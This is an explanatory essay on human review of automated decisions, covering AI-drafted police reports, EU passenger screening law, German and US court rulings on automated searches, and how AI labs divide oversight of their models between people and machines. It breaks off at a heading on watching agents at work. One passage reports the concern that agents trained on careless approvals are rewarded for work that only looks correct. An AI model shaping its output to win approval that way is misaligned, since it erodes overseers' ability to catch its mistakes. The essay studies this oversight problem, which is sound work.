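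The officer who was there can add what the draft leaves out, but only if they still remember it. In *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception* (2026), Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues had 432 people read an accurate summary of a domestic violence incident, and studied how an AI-generated report affected their memory of it a day later. The same team reports in *Can Current Safeguards Protect Against Misinformation In an AI-Generated Police-Incident Report?* (2026) that errors in such a report can distort people's memory of the incident, and that actively reviewing it protects them only partly. An officer who saw the incident may well remember it better than someone who read a summary, but the draft can still alter the memory the officer needs to correct it.

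### Does supervising AI make people worse at it?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that, over time, "oversight degrades the overseer". People who watch an agent do a task get less practice doing it themselves, and eventually lose the knowledge they need to spot its mistakes. They also lose track of what the agent is doing because they are no longer taking part. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this in 1983 as an irony of automation, in which a better machine leaves its operator less prepared for the rare occasion when it fails.

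Mitchell and colleagues add a newer worry, that developers may use people's approvals to train the next version of an agent. If tired users approve whatever is fluent and easy to skim, the training will reward the agent for work that looks fine at a glance, which makes careless approval even more likely.

This is a position paper with no new measurements. The decline of unused skills is well documented for older kinds of automation, but for AI agents the paper relies largely on users' own accounts and on studies of related activities, such as essay writing with a chatbot. This evidence makes it plausible that supervisors get worse, but doesn't show how quickly. Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, while an agent asks permission to act, often in the middle of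 a long plan the user must keep in mind. That is a real difference, though some users may adapt by learning which requests deserve attention.

### Better machines or better conditions?

Evidence that people review badly can be as good a reason to change how they work as to replace them with a machine. Barnett and Godjevac, consultants at the software company Autonomy, responded to the low agreement between legal reviewers by proposing software to help them and statistical quality control, in which a firm routinely samples its reviewers' decisions and corrects the errors.

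Better conditions may not be enough when the collection is very large. In the Enron exercise, the manual reviewers found 59% of the relevant documents on average. If two such reviewers each read everything and made independent mistakes, together they would find about 83%, slightly more than the software-assisted teams. In practice their mistakes would probably overlap more, so they would find less. They would also have to read about 100 times as many documents as those teams did, and would produce more false positives.

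The case for improving reviewers' conditions is stronger when there are fewer decisions and each matters more. Wolfe and colleagues found that short practice sessions with many targets and immediate feedback helped people stay alert when targets became rare again. Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors in an agent's work and giving reviewers who miss them a break, a different task or more training. They also suggest that reviewers regularly do the underlying work without AI, and that they record their own view before seeing the machine's output. Green also considers this last idea promising.

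These measures have drawbacks. Planted errors take up time that reviewers could spend on real ones, and an employer could use the results to punish staff instead of helping them. Users also tend to dislike designs that force them to think, and most police departments did not want Axon's nonsense sentences. But planted errors provide a direct measure of how much a reviewer catches.

For police reports, Adams suggests that officers first write or dictate notes on what they saw, then have the software turn the notes into prose, and finally edit every sentence. That would probably save even less time than Draft One does now, but it would record the officers' own observations before an AI draft could influence them.

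## When does the law require a person to check the machine?

Police departments can decide whether officers must write notes before they see an AI draft. But when governments screen air passengers, EU law requires a person to check every hit before the police act on it. German figures show how many people this checking takes.

The screening uses passenger name records (PNR), the files that airlines create when people book flights. A record can include the itinerary, contact details, means of payment, seat number and baggage. *The Grand Gala of PNR Litigations* (Kuşkonmaz, 2023) traces governments' interest in these records to the attacks of 11 September 2001. Police wanted to use them to find known suspects and to pick out risky travellers they did not already know about. The EU adopted its PNR Directive in 2016 and gave member states until May 2018 to put it into national law.

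### From booking to arrest

The European Commission's *On the review of Directive 2016/681* (2020) describes how the system works:

1. Airlines send the records of all passengers on flights into or out of the EU to a national passenger information unit, 24 to 48 hours before departure. Countries can choose to include flights within the EU.
2. Software compares the records with police databases of wanted people and objects. It also tests them against set criteria, such as a route that is longer and more expensive than a tourist would choose, or luggage that doesn't suit the length of the stay.
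3. The unit's staff check each hit, and confirm or discard it. A passenger may simply have the same name as a wanted person.
4. The unit sends confirmed hits to the police, customs or another authority, which decides what to do about the passenger.

After the software sorts the passengers, people make the decisions. In 2019 the software flagged about 590 of every 100,000 passengers. Staff discarded about 480 of those and passed on the other 110.

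### What the Court of Justice required

The Ligue des droits humains, a Belgian human rights organisation, challenged Belgium's version of the law in 2017. In *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), the Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, upheld the directive, but only on a narrow reading.

The Court noted that at least five in six of the people flagged in 2018 and 2019 were false positives. (The Commission's rounded percentages imply 84% in 2018 and 81% in 2019, so the second year was slightly below five in six.) It did not think this made the system unsuitable, since the screening had already found some dangerous passengers. But it held that the system's suitability "essentially depends on the proper functioning of the subsequent verification" by people.

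On the necessity claim, the Court accepted that every passenger on flights into and out of the EU could be screened and that software would do the first pass. Kuşkonmaz explains that the Court thought screening only selected groups on those flights would defeat the purpose of screening. But the Court did not accept that the software judges well enough for its results to be acted on alone, which is why a person must check them.

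The Court therefore set out what the check must involve. Each country must give its reviewers clear, objective criteria for deciding whether a hit concerns someone who may really be involved in terrorism or serious crime. Reviewers must also look for discriminatory results. If the check leaves no reasonable suspicion, the unit may not pass the hit on. The unit must keep records of its checks. The police may not rely on the automated result alone to make a decision that significantly harms someone. If the reviewer and the software disagree, the police must give preference to the reviewer where applicable.

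The ruling also restricts the software. The directive calls for "pre-determined" criteria, and the Court concluded that this rules out self-learning systems that can change the criteria, or the weight of each one, without human intervention or review. The Court reasoned that if nobody can tell why a program flagged a passenger, checking the hit may become pointless and the passenger may be unable to challenge it in court.

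Kuşkonmaz reads this as a de facto ban on machine learning. The wording is narrower, and would let a country train a model on past cases, freeze it, and have people approve every later change. But the Court's concern about opacity would also apply to a frozen model whose reasons were just as obscure. A reviewer can at least read a written rule about luggage and check whether the passenger fits it.

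### Can people check every hit?

Germany publishes enough figures to test this. The table combines two answers from the federal government (Bundesregierung) to parliament, *Sachstand und Gesetzgebungsvorhaben zur Fluggastdatenspeicherung in Deutschland* (2025) and *Verarbeitung von Fluggastdaten in Deutschland im Jahr 2025* (2026). Several hits on one passenger for the same flight count as one case, while frequent flyers count as new passengers each time they fly.

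| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Passengers | 153.7 million | 176.9 million |
| Cases from databases | 207,409 | 242,427 |
| Cases from set criteria | 6,831 | 4,615 |
| Cases passed on after a human check | 89,982 (42%) | 100,406 (41%) |
| Actions taken on wanted people found | 10,426 | 12,819 |
| Arrests (included in the row above) | 1,525 | 1,556 |
| Staff in the passenger unit | 93 (October 2025) | 100 (June 2026) |

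The unit's staff checked every case. If 93 people each work six productive hours a day, 220 days a year, they have about 123,000 hours for review, or 34 minutes for each of the 214,240 cases in 2024. The real figure must be lower, because the unit also handles investigators' requests for older records (7,120 in 2025) and has managers and other duties. But even if staff spent only a third of their time on these cases, they would have had 11 minutes for each.

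People can review each hit because the software flags only about one passenger in 700. Checking every passenger in 2024 for just one minute each would have taken about 1,900 people, who could not have compared the names with whole police databases from memory. Automation is therefore necessary for sorting the passengers, but not for deciding what to do about each hit.

The German workload may be unusually easy, though. About 98% of the cases in 2025 came from databases, where a reviewer mostly has to check whether two entries refer to the same person or object. About three-quarters of the referrals concerned objects, presumably many of them lost or stolen travel documents. It is harder to decide whether an odd route and a cash payment amount to reasonable suspicion, and the government doesn't give separate results for those cases. Only 83 sets of criteria were in use in October 2025, most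 of them for the federal police.

It is also hard to tell whether the software is improving. According to a document from the German parliament (Deutscher Bundestag), there were 441,608 technical hits in 2022, and staff passed on 87,845 of them (20%). The share was twice as high in 2024, but the newer figures group hits into cases, which could account for much of the change.

The arrests also do not show how much the screening adds, because border officers might have caught some of the 1,525 people at passport control anyway. The 616 arrests on flights within the EU are probably better evidence, since many of those flights have no routine passport check.

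### Other duties to involve a person

Several other EU laws require human involvement, but most of them do so later in the process or in fewer cases.

| Rule | What triggers it | What a person must do | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| PNR Directive | Any hit | Confirm or discard it before the police act | May 2018 |
| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Article 22 | A fully automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects | Take part in the decision, or reconsider it on request where an exception allows automation | May 2018 |
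| Law Enforcement Directive, Article 11 | A fully automated police decision that harms or significantly affects someone | Take part in the decision, unless a law permits automation with safeguards | May 2018 |
| Copyright Directive, Article 17 | A user's complaint about a blocked upload | Review the decision to block it | June 2021 |
| Digital Services Act, Article 20 | A complaint about a platform's moderation decision | Supervise the decision on the complaint | February 2024, earlier for the largest platforms |
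| AI Act, Article 14 | Use of a high-risk AI system | Understand, monitor and if necessary override it | December 2027 for most uses |

The GDPR, the EU's general privacy law, covers companies and most public bodies. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has serious effects on them, such as the refusal of a loan. Exceptions apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the result.

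The word "solely" creates a way around the rule, because an organisation can add an employee who approves whatever the machine recommends. The Court of Justice considered a similar problem in its SCHUFA ruling of December 2023. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that scores people on how likely they are to repay their debts. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score, and SCHUFA argued that the bank had made the decision. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led banks to refuse a consumer loan.

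Otherwise the applicant could have been left without protection from either company. SCHUFA would have had no duties under Article 22 because it didn't make the decision, and the bank could not have explained a score it hadn't calculated. Under the ruling, what matters is how much the score influences the decision in practice, even if someone at the bank signs it. But the court did not define how heavily a bank must rely on a score for Article 22 to apply. If a bank follows 95% of the scores, its staff may be approving them by reflex, or the scores may be good.

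Police work mostly falls under a separate law, the Law Enforcement Directive. Its Article 11 bans fully automated decisions that have an adverse legal effect on people or significantly affect them, unless EU or national law authorises them and provides safeguards, including at least the right to obtain human intervention. A parliament can therefore allow the police to automate a decision, as long as somebody will review it if the person affected asks. The rule for air passengers is stricter because staff must check every hit, even if the passenger never learns of it.

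This difference matters because people can't ask for a review of something they don't know about. A loan applicant at least knows that the bank said no, but a traveller whom the police watch discreetly after a hit may never find out.

### Checks that begin with a complaint

The Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, lets software remove a post without human involvement. If the user complains, Article 20 requires the platform to decide the complaint "under the supervision of appropriately qualified staff", and not solely by automated means. Users can also complain if the platform leaves up a post they reported. The smallest companies are exempt.

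This greatly reduces the review load. In the most recent quarter in the YouTube table above, the company removed 9.5 million videos worldwide and received 482,000 appeals. If each check took ten minutes, checking all the removals would take about 4,800 people, and checking only the appeals would take about 240. But errors stay in place when nobody complains, as probably happened with many of the videos that YouTube wrongly removed in spring 2020.

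The wording also allows much less than a full review. Having one qualified employee oversee a system that settles thousands of complaints might count as supervision, though the ban on relying solely on automated means should require more. YouTube sends every appeal to a person, which is more than the text strictly requires.

Upload filters raised the question of whether a later human check can excuse a bad filter. Article 17 of the 2019 Copyright Directive makes video-sharing and similar platforms liable for pirated uploads unless, among other things, they make best efforts to block works that rights holders have identified. Poland asked the Court of Justice to strike out the central parts of this rule, arguing that platforms could comply only by filtering everything users upload, which would violate freedom of expression.

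In *Poland v Parliament and Council* (April 2022), the Court accepted the necessity claim, agreeing with Poland that platforms would have to use automatic filtering tools, depending on how much users upload. Nobody at the hearing had been able to name an alternative. The Court still upheld the rule because the law also protects lawful uploads. A filter that cannot adequately tell lawful from unlawful material is incompatible with freedom of expression. Platforms also cannot be made to block something if they would need to assess it independently to know whether it is illegal. If a user complains about a block, a person must review it.

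The distinction is similar to the one between matching and classifying. Software can recognise a whole film, but it may not be able to tell whether a clip from it is part of a parody, which the law allows.

Two months later, the same Court tolerated a passenger screening system in which about five hits in six were wrong. The timing of the harm helps reconcile the two rulings. If the human check works, a false hit on a passenger should lead only to an official reading the record, which is still an intrusion but happens before the police stop anyone. A blocked video disappears at once, and a successful complaint may restore it only after the news event or election it was about has passed. A filter that acts before any human check therefore needs to be far more precise than one that only sends cases to reviewers.

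None of these rules requires anyone to check what the software doesn't flag. The Court acknowledged that passenger screening can miss people, but staff review only hits, so their reviews can show how often hits are wrong but not how often the system misses someone it should flag. Officials could check a random sample of unflagged passengers, as lawyers do with documents their software discards, but that would intrude on people with no known link to a crime.

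### Oversight built into the system

Article 14 of the AI Act applies before there is any hit, decision or complaint. It covers "high-risk" AI systems, including many used in policing, border control, employment and credit scoring. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people responsible must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. Under Article 26, organisations that use such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

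For most systems, this does not mean that a person must check each result. The main exception is software that identifies people remotely by their faces or other physical features. Nobody may act on such a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. But EU or national lawmakers can waive the second check in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if they consider the requirement disproportionate. In these areas, a wrong match can lead to arrest or deportation. Waiting for a second reviewer could be dangerous when a suspect is about to leave a station, but a waiver need not be limited to emergencies.

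None of these duties is binding yet. They were due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them a few weeks beforehand with *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, gives the new date as 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists as high-risk. According to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*, these include law enforcement and border management, and the delay is meant to leave time for the technical standards that companies need. For AI that serves as a safety component in products such as machinery, the date is now 2 August 2028.

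### Do these duties produce real checks?

A duty to involve a person can lead to review in name only, because signing off takes much less work than investigating. Green's evidence on oversight rules gives good reason to worry about this. In Verfassungsblog's *Automated predictive threat detection after Ligue des Droits Humains* (2023), the legal scholars Christian Thönnes and Niovi Vavoula make a similar objection to passenger screening. They doubt that officials can meaningfully review thousands of false matches. They note that the Court left the detailed rules for the check to member states and never said how many false positives would be too many. They also warn that reviewers may be more willing to accept a hit that fits their own prejudices. This bias is harder to detect than a habit of accepting every hit.

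German staff discarded about 124,000 cases in 2024, or 58% of the total, so they were not approving whatever the software sent them. But many of the discarded cases may have been easy, such as a person who shared a wanted man's name but not his date of birth. The discard rate doesn't show how often staff pass on an innocent person in a difficult case, or discard a real match.

Reviewers may not know which of their judgments were wrong, and without that knowledge they have little chance to improve. The European Commission found that in some countries the police told the passenger information units little about what happened after a referral. Some cited confidentiality or data protection, and many investigations take a long time.

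Of these rules, those for air passengers do the most to prevent review in name only. The reviewer can check a hit against objective criteria, and an inspector can see from the records what was done. Passengers must be able to understand how the criteria work, including those for the human check, well enough to decide whether to go to court. If they do, the judge must be able to examine the evidence, and so must the passenger unless state security is at risk.

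These safeguards depend on national governments. The European Data Protection Board's *Statement 2/2025 on the implementation of the PNR Directive* (2025), from the body that brings together Europe's privacy regulators, specifies that a suspected link between a passenger's flight and a serious crime must rest on facts, not just a police officer's "purely subjective expectation". The Board issued the statement almost three years after the ruling and was still urging countries to amend their laws to comply.

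Part of the GDPR's safeguard comes from regulators' 2018 guidelines, under which a reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider the relevant data. A company that adds a person just for show remains bound by Article 22. In 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied this reasoning in a case about drivers whose accounts Uber had closed for alleged fraud. It found that Uber had not shown that its staff's involvement was much more than symbolic.

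The Digital Services Act relies more on public reporting. Platforms must publish how many complaints they receive, how often they reverse a decision, and the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated tools. The largest platforms must also describe their moderation staff for each official EU language. Outsiders can use these reports to work out whether a platform has enough staff to handle its complaints, but not whether the staff handle them well.

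The AI Act requires reviewers to have competence, training and authority, and its mention of automation bias shows that legislators knew about the problem. But Green's evidence suggests that being aware of the bias is a weak remedy. Neither the AI Act nor any of the other rules sets a minimum time for a check or requires organisations to test reviewers on cases with known answers. The German government reports how many cases its staff discard, but not how often they make mistakes.

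## Does the volume of data justify collecting and searching all of it?

German officials check hits on air passengers only after software has searched everybody's records. In *Automated data analysis* (2023), the German Federal Constitutional Court ruled on the separate question of whether the police may run such a search at all. The case concerned the police laws of two states, Hesse and Hamburg.

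Both laws let police link their databases and search them together. Hesse bought the Gotham program from the American company Palantir in 2017 and ran it as hessenDATA. It had 2,099 authorised users, and police used it in about 14,000 cases a year. The program drew on three police databases, phone records, the contents of seized phones and messages between officers across the state. These records can contain information on victims and witnesses as well as suspects.

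Hesse's government defended its law as necessary. It told the Court that police face growing amounts of data in more and more formats, and that ordinary searches of their records are a poor way to find signs of terrorism or organised crime, especially when time is short. When the state introduced the law, it had also cited the murders by the neo-Nazi group NSU, which exposed how poorly police shared information.

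### Slow work as a safeguard

The Court accepted most of this. It agreed that overcoming the practical limits of human work is a legitimate aim, and that any less intrusive method would be worse at finding the same clues. But it recognised that those limits had protected people.

German law restricts what police can do with data they already hold, under a principle called purpose limitation. They may reuse data for the same task, or for a new purpose serious enough to have justified collecting it. The Court noted that this principle dates from a time when people did most of the reviewing and linking of records, which limited how much could be analyzed. An officer could look up a suspect in the files, but nobody had time to work out the movements, habits and friends of everyone in them. Software may be able to do that. The Court concluded that purpose limitation may therefore no longer be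 enough, and that the state must justify the analysis as well as the original collection.

How strong the justification must be depends on what the analysis can reveal.

| What the analysis can reveal | What the police need |
|---|---|
| Detailed profiles of people, or new suspicions about people with no known link to a crime | Specific facts that point to a danger to life, liberty, national security or something equally important |
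| Less than that, but more than officers could have found by hand | Either specific facts that point to a danger of fairly serious crime, or weaker signs of a danger to life, liberty or national security |
| No more than officers could realistically have found by hand, or only which places are dangerous | Purpose limitation may be enough |

Legislators can make a power less intrusive by restricting the data or the methods. They can exclude information from bugged homes, for example, or limit searches to suspects and their close contacts. Looking up one named suspect in several databases is only mildly intrusive. Software that looks for statistical patterns without any search term, or scores how dangerous somebody is, intrudes much further, because it can direct suspicion at people who have given the police no reason for it. But the Court counted it in automation's favour that a computer compares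 records in seconds and the police take no further action against people who don't match.

In 2023, the German Federal Constitutional Court ruled that laws in Hesse and Hamburg were unconstitutional because they let police analyse almost any data by almost any method before there was an identifiable danger. In its summary, *Legislation in Hesse and Hamburg regarding automated data analysis* (2023), the Court warned that police could create comprehensive profiles "with just one click". It judged the laws by what they permitted, even though software capable of unlimited analysis did not yet exist and Hamburg had never used its power. The Court struck down Hamburg's provision and let Hesse keep its own until the end of September 2023, under tighter conditions. The ruling covered only searches meant to prevent future crimes, which made up about 12,000 of Hesse's 14,000 cases, and did not affect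 a separate power to avert specific dangers. German states have since passed new police laws.

### The same work, only faster?

The least strict standard in the table applies to analysis that reveals no more about people's lives than police could have found without automation, "albeit more slowly and laboriously". For example, a detective might spend half an hour searching three databases for a suspect's phone number. A program that finds the same entries in a second reveals nothing more about the suspect.

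Much of what Hesse's police did may have been this kind of work. If searching by hand had taken a full day for each of the 14,000 cases, 64 officers working 220 days a year could have done it all in a year.

Now suppose a force has records on a million people and wants software to find unknown connections among them. The number of possible pairs is

1,000,000 × 999,999 / 2 ≈ 500 billion

At one second per pair, the comparison would occupy about 105,000 people for a year. No police force has ever done this by hand, so the software gives the police a new ability rather than speeding up work they already did.

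The necessity claim doesn't justify the software by itself. If officers could have done the work given enough time, the police can defend the software as a faster way of doing the same work, but not as necessary. If no realistic number of officers could have done it, the software is necessary, but it gives the police a new ability, and they must explain why they should have it.

The police may still have a good reason to search all of it. The Court allows even very intrusive analysis when specific facts point to a danger to someone's life. In such cases the danger justifies the search, and the volume of data explains only why the police need software to carry it out.

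Nobody designed filing cabinets to protect privacy, and slow searches protected murderers as well as bystanders. Even so, a legislature that lets police keep witnesses' details for years may have accepted this partly because few officers would ever look at them. Once looking takes almost no effort, the legislature should reconsider the rule, even if it decides to keep it.

The word "realistically" is a weakness of the standard. A force with 50 analysts can find out more by hand than one with five, so the mildest test could become easier to pass as a force hires more people. The standard is also unclear about how to treat a million simple searches, each of which an officer could have done. The Court's concern with how many people an analysis affects suggests that the total should matter too.

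### Following people into the past

American judges have also treated the difficulty of police work as a protection. In *Chatrie v. United States*, decided on 29 June 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court considered whether police carry out a search when they obtain a phone's location history from Google. If they do, the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution applies, and police generally need a warrant. To get one, they must show a judge probable cause and describe specifically what they want to search.

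In 2019 a man robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, of $195,000. Police had no suspect, so they obtained a geofence warrant, which covers all the phones in a given area at a given time. Google first supplied anonymous data on the 19 users who had been within 150 metres of the building during an hour around the robbery. The police chose nine of them, and Google supplied two hours of those users' movements, inside and outside the area. The police then chose three, and Google gave their names, including Okello Chatrie's.

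Such requests grew very quickly. Google received its first geofence warrant in 2016, 982 in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020.

The Court held that obtaining the data was a search. It relied on its earlier reasoning that following a suspect for a long time used to be "difficult and costly and therefore rarely undertaken", so people could reasonably expect the police not to do it. The government argued that two hours of data was too little to count as a search. The Court replied that even two hours can show a visit to a psychiatrist or a political rally, and that the police could pick whichever hours they liked from a record of everything.

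Justice Gorsuch agreed that there had been a search, but on other grounds. He asked why digitally tracking someone for an hour or two should invade their privacy if having an officer follow them for the same time would not. This is the defence that a machine only does the same work faster. The majority answered that location history lets police look back in time without having chosen anyone to follow. The Virginia officers applied for their warrant 25 days after the robbery. By then it was too late for any number of officers to follow the 19 people, so the phone data did not replace any work the police could have done.

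The Court left the lower court to decide whether this warrant was valid. Justice Jackson, joined by Justice Sotomayor, would have gone further, objecting that the police, rather than a judge, chose whose data to examine at the second and third steps. The police had first asked for more data on all 19 users, and narrowed the list only because Google insisted. Google has since moved location histories onto users' devices and says it can no longer answer these warrants, though police can still send them to other companies.

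### Taking the whole computer

When police seize a computer, they often take everything on it and look for the relevant files later. Rule 41 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure, which governs federal search warrants, has expressly allowed this since 2009. *Recommendation for changes to Criminal Rule 41* (Whitley, 2016) quotes the drafting committee's explanation that computers hold so much that it is "often impractical" to review everything at the scene. A judge may set a deadline for the later review, but the committee set no standard one, partly because of the workload of computer laboratories.

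This is a modest version of the necessity claim. The committee said only that officers often cannot sort the files on the spot, not that they may use whatever they find. But officers who take everything to find a few files may be tempted to read the rest.

That happened in the case behind *United States v. Comprehensive Drug Testing, Inc.* (2010), decided by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. In 2002, American baseball players agreed to anonymous drug tests, meant only to establish whether more than 5% of them were taking banned substances. Federal agents investigating a steroid supplier learned that ten players had tested positive and obtained a warrant for those players' records at the company that ran the tests.

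The agents' application listed the general hazards of searching computers, such as misnamed files, encryption, booby traps and the volume of data. The judge let them take equipment and data away to sort if necessary, but required trained computer staff to separate the ten players' records from the rest.

At the company's office, staff offered to hand over the information on the ten players. The agents instead copied a directory that also held results for hundreds of other baseball players and for people in 13 other sports organisations. A computer specialist was present, but the lead investigator took control of the copy, read the other players' results and used them to get more warrants. The Ninth Circuit found no sign that anyone had needed to decrypt files or disable booby traps.

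Judge Bea, who agreed with the outcome, explained that the agents could have sorted the data with little work. The results were in an Excel spreadsheet, so the investigator could have copied the ten players' rows into a blank sheet and read only those. The agents had justified taking so much data by saying it was difficult to sort.

The government argued that it could keep the other results under the plain view doctrine, which lets officers seize evidence of a crime that they come across during a lawful search, such as a gun on a kitchen table. But if officers must open every file on a computer in case the evidence they want is hidden there, everything on the computer comes into plain view. The Ninth Circuit warned that this gave agents a strong incentive to take more than they needed, and that every warrant for electronic data could become "in effect, a general warrant", the kind of unlimited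 permission to search that the Fourth Amendment forbids.

The court upheld the orders to return the other players' data. It also reaffirmed its rule, from a 1982 case about paper files, that a judge should approve removing documents in bulk only if officers cannot feasibly sort them on site and have no other practical alternative. Under this approach, agents must show that sorting the files in question on site is infeasible, and must then separate what they were allowed to take from the rest.

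Chief Judge Kozinski and four colleagues wanted more specific safeguards:

- The government should give up the right to use the plain view doctrine in searches of digital evidence.
- Specialists or an independent third party should do the sorting, and should not tell investigators about anything outside the warrant.
- Applications should describe the actual risk that someone will destroy data, as well as the theoretical one.
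- Investigators should examine only the data for which they have probable cause, and the government should return or destroy the rest.

The court had included such guidelines in its main opinion in 2009. Elena Kagan, who later wrote the *Chatrie* opinion, was then the government's chief advocate before the Supreme Court. She argued that the guidelines discouraged prosecutors from seeking warrants, according to the Berkeley Technology Law Journal's *Ninth Circuit Relaxes Electronic Search Procedures* (2010). EPIC (2010), a privacy group that had supported the guidelines, reported that the court removed them when it reheard the case. They remain only as advice in Kozinski's separate opinion, which is not binding.

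Judge Callahan objected even to the advice, because she thought that keeping computer staff separate from investigators would be costly and that courts should develop the plain view doctrine case by case. The cost is a fair concern for a small police force, but it was no obstacle in this case because a trained specialist was already in the room.

Software can make this kind of separation easier. A program that extracts ten rows without showing anyone the rest intrudes less than a specialist who reads the whole file. But a program can also search a seized computer for evidence of crimes that nobody suspected. Kozinski therefore advised that police should not use software that recognises known illegal files unless the warrant specifically allows it.

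### Files that no person has opened

Google runs such software on its users' files and reports the matches. As a private company, it needs no warrant. Often no person has looked at the files before the police receive the reports, and American appeals courts disagree about whether an officer may open the files without a warrant.

The dispute concerns the private search doctrine. The Fourth Amendment restricts only the government, so if a private party has already searched something, the police may repeat that search without a warrant but may not go beyond it. In a 1984 case, employees of the delivery company FedEx opened a package and then showed it to federal agents. The Supreme Court held that the agents needed no warrant to look inside, because they would learn nothing the employees had not already learned.

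Google's software matches a user's file when the file has the same hash as a picture that somebody else uploaded. A Google employee or contractor has viewed that earlier picture, and the company has stored its hash. Courts disagree about whether this means that Google has already looked at the second file.

The appeals courts for the Fifth and Sixth Circuits held, in *Reddick* (2018) and *Miller* (2020), that police need no warrant to open a file whose hash exactly matches that of a known file. They reasoned that an officer who opens an exact copy of a known file learns almost nothing new. The court in *Miller* put the chance of two different files sharing a hash by coincidence at about one in nine quintillion.

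The Ninth Circuit in *United States v. Wilson* (2021) and the Second Circuit in *United States v. Maher* (2024) instead required a warrant. The Second Circuit reasoned that Google's software had only matched two numbers, while the officer who opened Maher's file learned what the picture showed, including the child's apparent age. Google could not have told her this, because it apparently does not keep the original pictures. Both courts added that Fourth Amendment rights are personal, so looking at one user's copy does not remove another user's privacy. According to the police training company Lexipol, the Fourth Circuit also required a warrant in 2026, because the detective's viewing revealed information that the algorithm had not.

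The strict view is more convincing about what the officer learns by opening the file. If police learned everything they needed from the match, they would have no reason to open it. The other courts are right that an exact match leaves very little doubt that the file is illegal, but that is a reason for a judge to grant a warrant quickly and doesn't necessarily justify opening the file without one.

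The nine-quintillion figure also doesn't apply to looser matches. In the D.C. Circuit's *United States v. Johnson* (2026), Google's software could flag a video if any part of it resembled part of a known one, or if it was a slightly altered copy of one. The court knew of no ruling that applied the private search doctrine to inexact matches, and declined to do so itself. In Maher's case, the government seems to have offered no evidence of how reliable Google's matching was.

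The disagreement matters less in practice than it seems to. The Second Circuit thought that a match may well provide probable cause, in which case police who must get a warrant would still get the evidence, only later. The detective in Johnson's case applied for a warrant after opening three or four of about 220 files. The magistrate judge found probable cause but refused to sign because he thought no warrant was necessary. The D.C. Circuit upheld Johnson's conviction because the detective had relied on that advice in good faith, and the Second Circuit upheld Maher's on similar grounds.

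These prosecutions also show what the software can achieve. According to *Hashing It Out*, in the Berkeley Journal of Criminal Law, the case against Miller depended entirely on Google's match. He was sentenced to 150 months in prison.

Google could avoid the legal question by having an employee open each file before reporting it, as it sometimes does. It sent 547,875 reports in 2020. If each contained about a dozen files, as Johnson's 19 reports did, about 80 people could have checked every file at a minute apiece. Google can clearly afford to employ them. A better objection is that they would spend their days looking at child abuse, much of which someone has already had to look at.

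## Which judgments have AI labs kept for people?

Google sometimes has an employee open a file that its software has flagged. It must similarly choose which judgments about its own AI models to keep for people, because nobody could check everything the models do. OpenAI and Anthropic face the same choice, which arises at five stages.

| Stage | What machines do | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Rating answers in training | Compare and grade answers | Write the principles and rate some answers |
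| Reviewing code | Write most of the code and comment on it | Steer most changes and sign off |
| Watching agents at work | Read the records and investigate alerts | Respond to the alerts that remain |
| Testing before release | Run and score many of the tests | Attack the model and weigh the results |
| Deciding on release | Supply much of the evidence | Decide |

Few of the roles in the last column are guaranteed. Most are stated practice, which a lab can change at any time, and the labs' documents don't cover some points. Published safety policies are somewhat more binding, because a California law, SB 53, requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it.

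### Rating answers and reviewing code

Since Constitutional AI, people have rated only part of what a model learns from. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 (2025), the report it published with those models, lists both human feedback and Constitutional AI among the training methods. Hired workers still chose between answers, but the card doesn't give their share of the ratings. In its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI credits the model's better behaviour partly to changes in grading during reinforcement learning, but doesn't say whether people or models did the grading. Neither document contains a promise to keep human raters.

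Labs have been more open about code. AI wrote a quarter of Google's new code in late 2024 and 75% in 2026, but engineers still approve what it writes, according to Bang Premier's *Google lets AI take over 75 per cent of coding*. Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*.

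That 88% doesn't measure review. An engineer can steer an agent with two sentences and never read the code it writes, and a change that needed no steering may still require an engineer's sign-off. The sign-off doesn't show how long the engineer spent reading the change, either. Boonstra (2026), an engineer in Google's Office of the CTO, writes that AI has moved the bottleneck from writing code to reviewing and integrating it. If AI doubles the amount of code and the number of reviewers stays the same, each line gets half the attention, even though an engineer still signs off on every change.

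*Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a list of complaints by Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, including that Claude now "leads" 26% of Anthropic's AI development tasks. A task is not a code change, and leading one may still involve a lot of human help, so comparing this figure with Google's doesn't show that Anthropic's people do less than Google's.

Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, has said that Google will never fully drop human oversight of AI that helps to build its successors (Faisal, 2026, *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*). He said this in an interview, so it is not a binding commitment, and Google could keep to it with only a single human check.

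### Watching agents at work

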